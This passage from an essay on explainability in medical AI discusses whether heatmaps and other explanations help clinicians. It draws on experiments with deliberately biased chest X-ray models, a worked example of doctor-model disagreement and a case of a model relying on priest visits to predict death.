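Patients have a better claim to an explanation when a model is used to decide who gets a scarce resource. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that predicts kidney damage being used to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused will want to know which facts counted against him and whether they were correct, and he can't learn that from the model's AUC. Babic and colleagues would use a model that is interpretable by design here, even if it were less accurate. Rudin recommends such models for all high-stakes decisions.

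The review replies that patients can still appeal if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. That is true only if the person sometimes departs from the model's ranking, because appealing to a committee that approves the ranking every time achieves nothing.

Some critics also argue that it's unfair to hold doctors responsible for outputs they can't understand. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could explain how one works. But engineers can check a scanner's images by scanning a test object with known contents. Physicists can also explain how the scanner works, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a chest X-ray network has learned.

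An explanation makes it fairer to blame a doctor for following a wrong output only if the explanation would have helped her recognise the mistake. Otherwise, an explanation such as a heatmap could make her look more responsible without giving her any more control.

### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this question in *JAMA* in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. These clinicians read accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

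Each clinician was due to assess nine patients. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI and the next six with a model's predictions. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague instead. In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

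Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy almost four times as much as the accurate models raised it. The loss was about 2.3 percentage points smaller with heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't show that heatmaps helped. They could have recovered more than half of the loss, but even then clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no model.

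The University of Michigan reports that the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still did worse than they had without the model, so misleading heatmaps don't seem to have been the main problem. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Even a faithful explanation may fail if the doctor doesn't know that bright patches over the bones are a reason to distrust the model.

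The clinicians worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine anyone and no patient was at risk. Half of the AI cases also came from a biased model, a far larger share than a hospital would want.

Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what an explanation is supposed to achieve. The result may have been better than Jabbour's because radiologists read images for a living, while most of Jabbour's participants didn't.

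A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. If every surgeon read every scan, the heatmap added about seven correct readings out of 875. That gain wasn't statistically significant, and it might only reflect another look at the scan, since the heatmap came last.

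In another of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. *Counterfactual* explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better than LIME and a third method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The result is promising for explanations that show more than a location in the image. But the participants weren't clinicians, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

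The same caution applies to a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability. The survey measured how plausible the explanations seemed to clinicians, and Grad-CAM has done poorly in some tests of faithfulness.

Experiments outside medicine have mixed results too. Hatherley and colleagues cite one in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. In others, explanations made people more likely to follow automated advice uncritically, or made people and AI perform worse together. Hatherley and colleagues think good design can reduce these risks, for example by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

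Trust is a particularly poor measure of an explanation's value. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues mention, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Tests of explanations therefore need a placebo, and *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes one. For ten cases, the researchers created faulty explanations by shuffling the scores among the features. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the model's suggested dose, and then with a faulty explanation as well, without being told it was faulty.

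If genuine explanations help no more than shuffled ones, their content doesn't help. But the insulin study's measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. Reporting the two separately would be better, because a shuffled explanation might make a doctor more confident without improving the dose.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

An explanation matters most when a doctor thinks the model is wrong. Here are invented results for 1,000 X-rays that a doctor and a model each checked for pneumonia.

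| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 790 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 110 | 40 |

The model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%. They disagree on 170 films, and the model is right on 110 of those, or 65%. A doctor who knows only the overall figures might assume that the model has a 90% chance of being right when it contradicts her. A hospital can find the 65% figure in a silent trial by recording the doctors' own diagnoses, without explaining the model.

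If the doctor always follows the model, she will be right 90% of the time. A perfect explanation would help her spot the 60 films on which she is right and the model is wrong, raising her accuracy to 96%. Suppose a more realistic explanation leads her to overrule the model on 50 of the 170 films, and she is right on 35 of them. She gains 35 correct diagnoses and loses 15, so her accuracy rises to 92%. If the explanation is useless and she picks the 50 films at random, she will be right on about 18 and wrong on 32, and her accuracy will fall to about 88.6%.

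An explanation could pass this test without being faithful. A heatmap that happened to look odd whenever the network was wrong would help doctors, even if it didn't show what the network relied on. But a new scanner might break the link between odd heatmaps and wrong answers, and nobody would know without testing again. An explanation that hasn't been shown to be faithful therefore needs the same validation as the model, repeated as often.

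Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations make doctors more accurate, and their best evidence for this is an experiment that measured accuracy. They are therefore asking hospitals to trust explanations for the same kind of reason that Durán and Jongsma give for trusting models, which weakens the contrast between the two views.

### Acting on incomplete tests

Validation is never complete. A good test of one version of a model gives doctors reason to expect a similar error rate from that version when it does the same task on similar patients. They can't be as confident about a group of patients whose results nobody measured separately, and the test can't expose a shortcut that works at every hospital included in it.

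*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) suggests seven questions for doctors to ask before they trust an AI tool. They include whether anyone has studied patients like theirs, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails. None of the seven is about why the model produced a particular output.

How much testing a model needs depends on what the doctor will do with its output. The network for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a chest drain. A doctor could still reasonably take a second look at an X-ray when the network flags it, since checking a false alarm takes a minute or two. But it would be reckless to leave an X-ray unread because the network hadn't flagged it.

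Even if a model were perfectly tested, doctors would still have to decide how to act on its output. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the model and want to keep the baby safe, but they disagree about which risk is worse. An explanation of the model's output wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

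However, explanations can reveal problems that a hospital's tests miss. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many items in patients' records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The visits predicted death well at the hospital where they were recorded, so testing the model on more of that hospital's patients wouldn't have revealed a problem. But at a hospital where priests visit everyone, or hardly anyone, the predictions could be badly wrong.

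Someone at the hospital needs to see this explanation once, before the model goes into use, but doctors don't need to see it at the bedside. It doesn't have to be proven faithful, because the hospital can test it by deleting the priests' visits from a few hundred old records, running the model again and counting how many predictions change.
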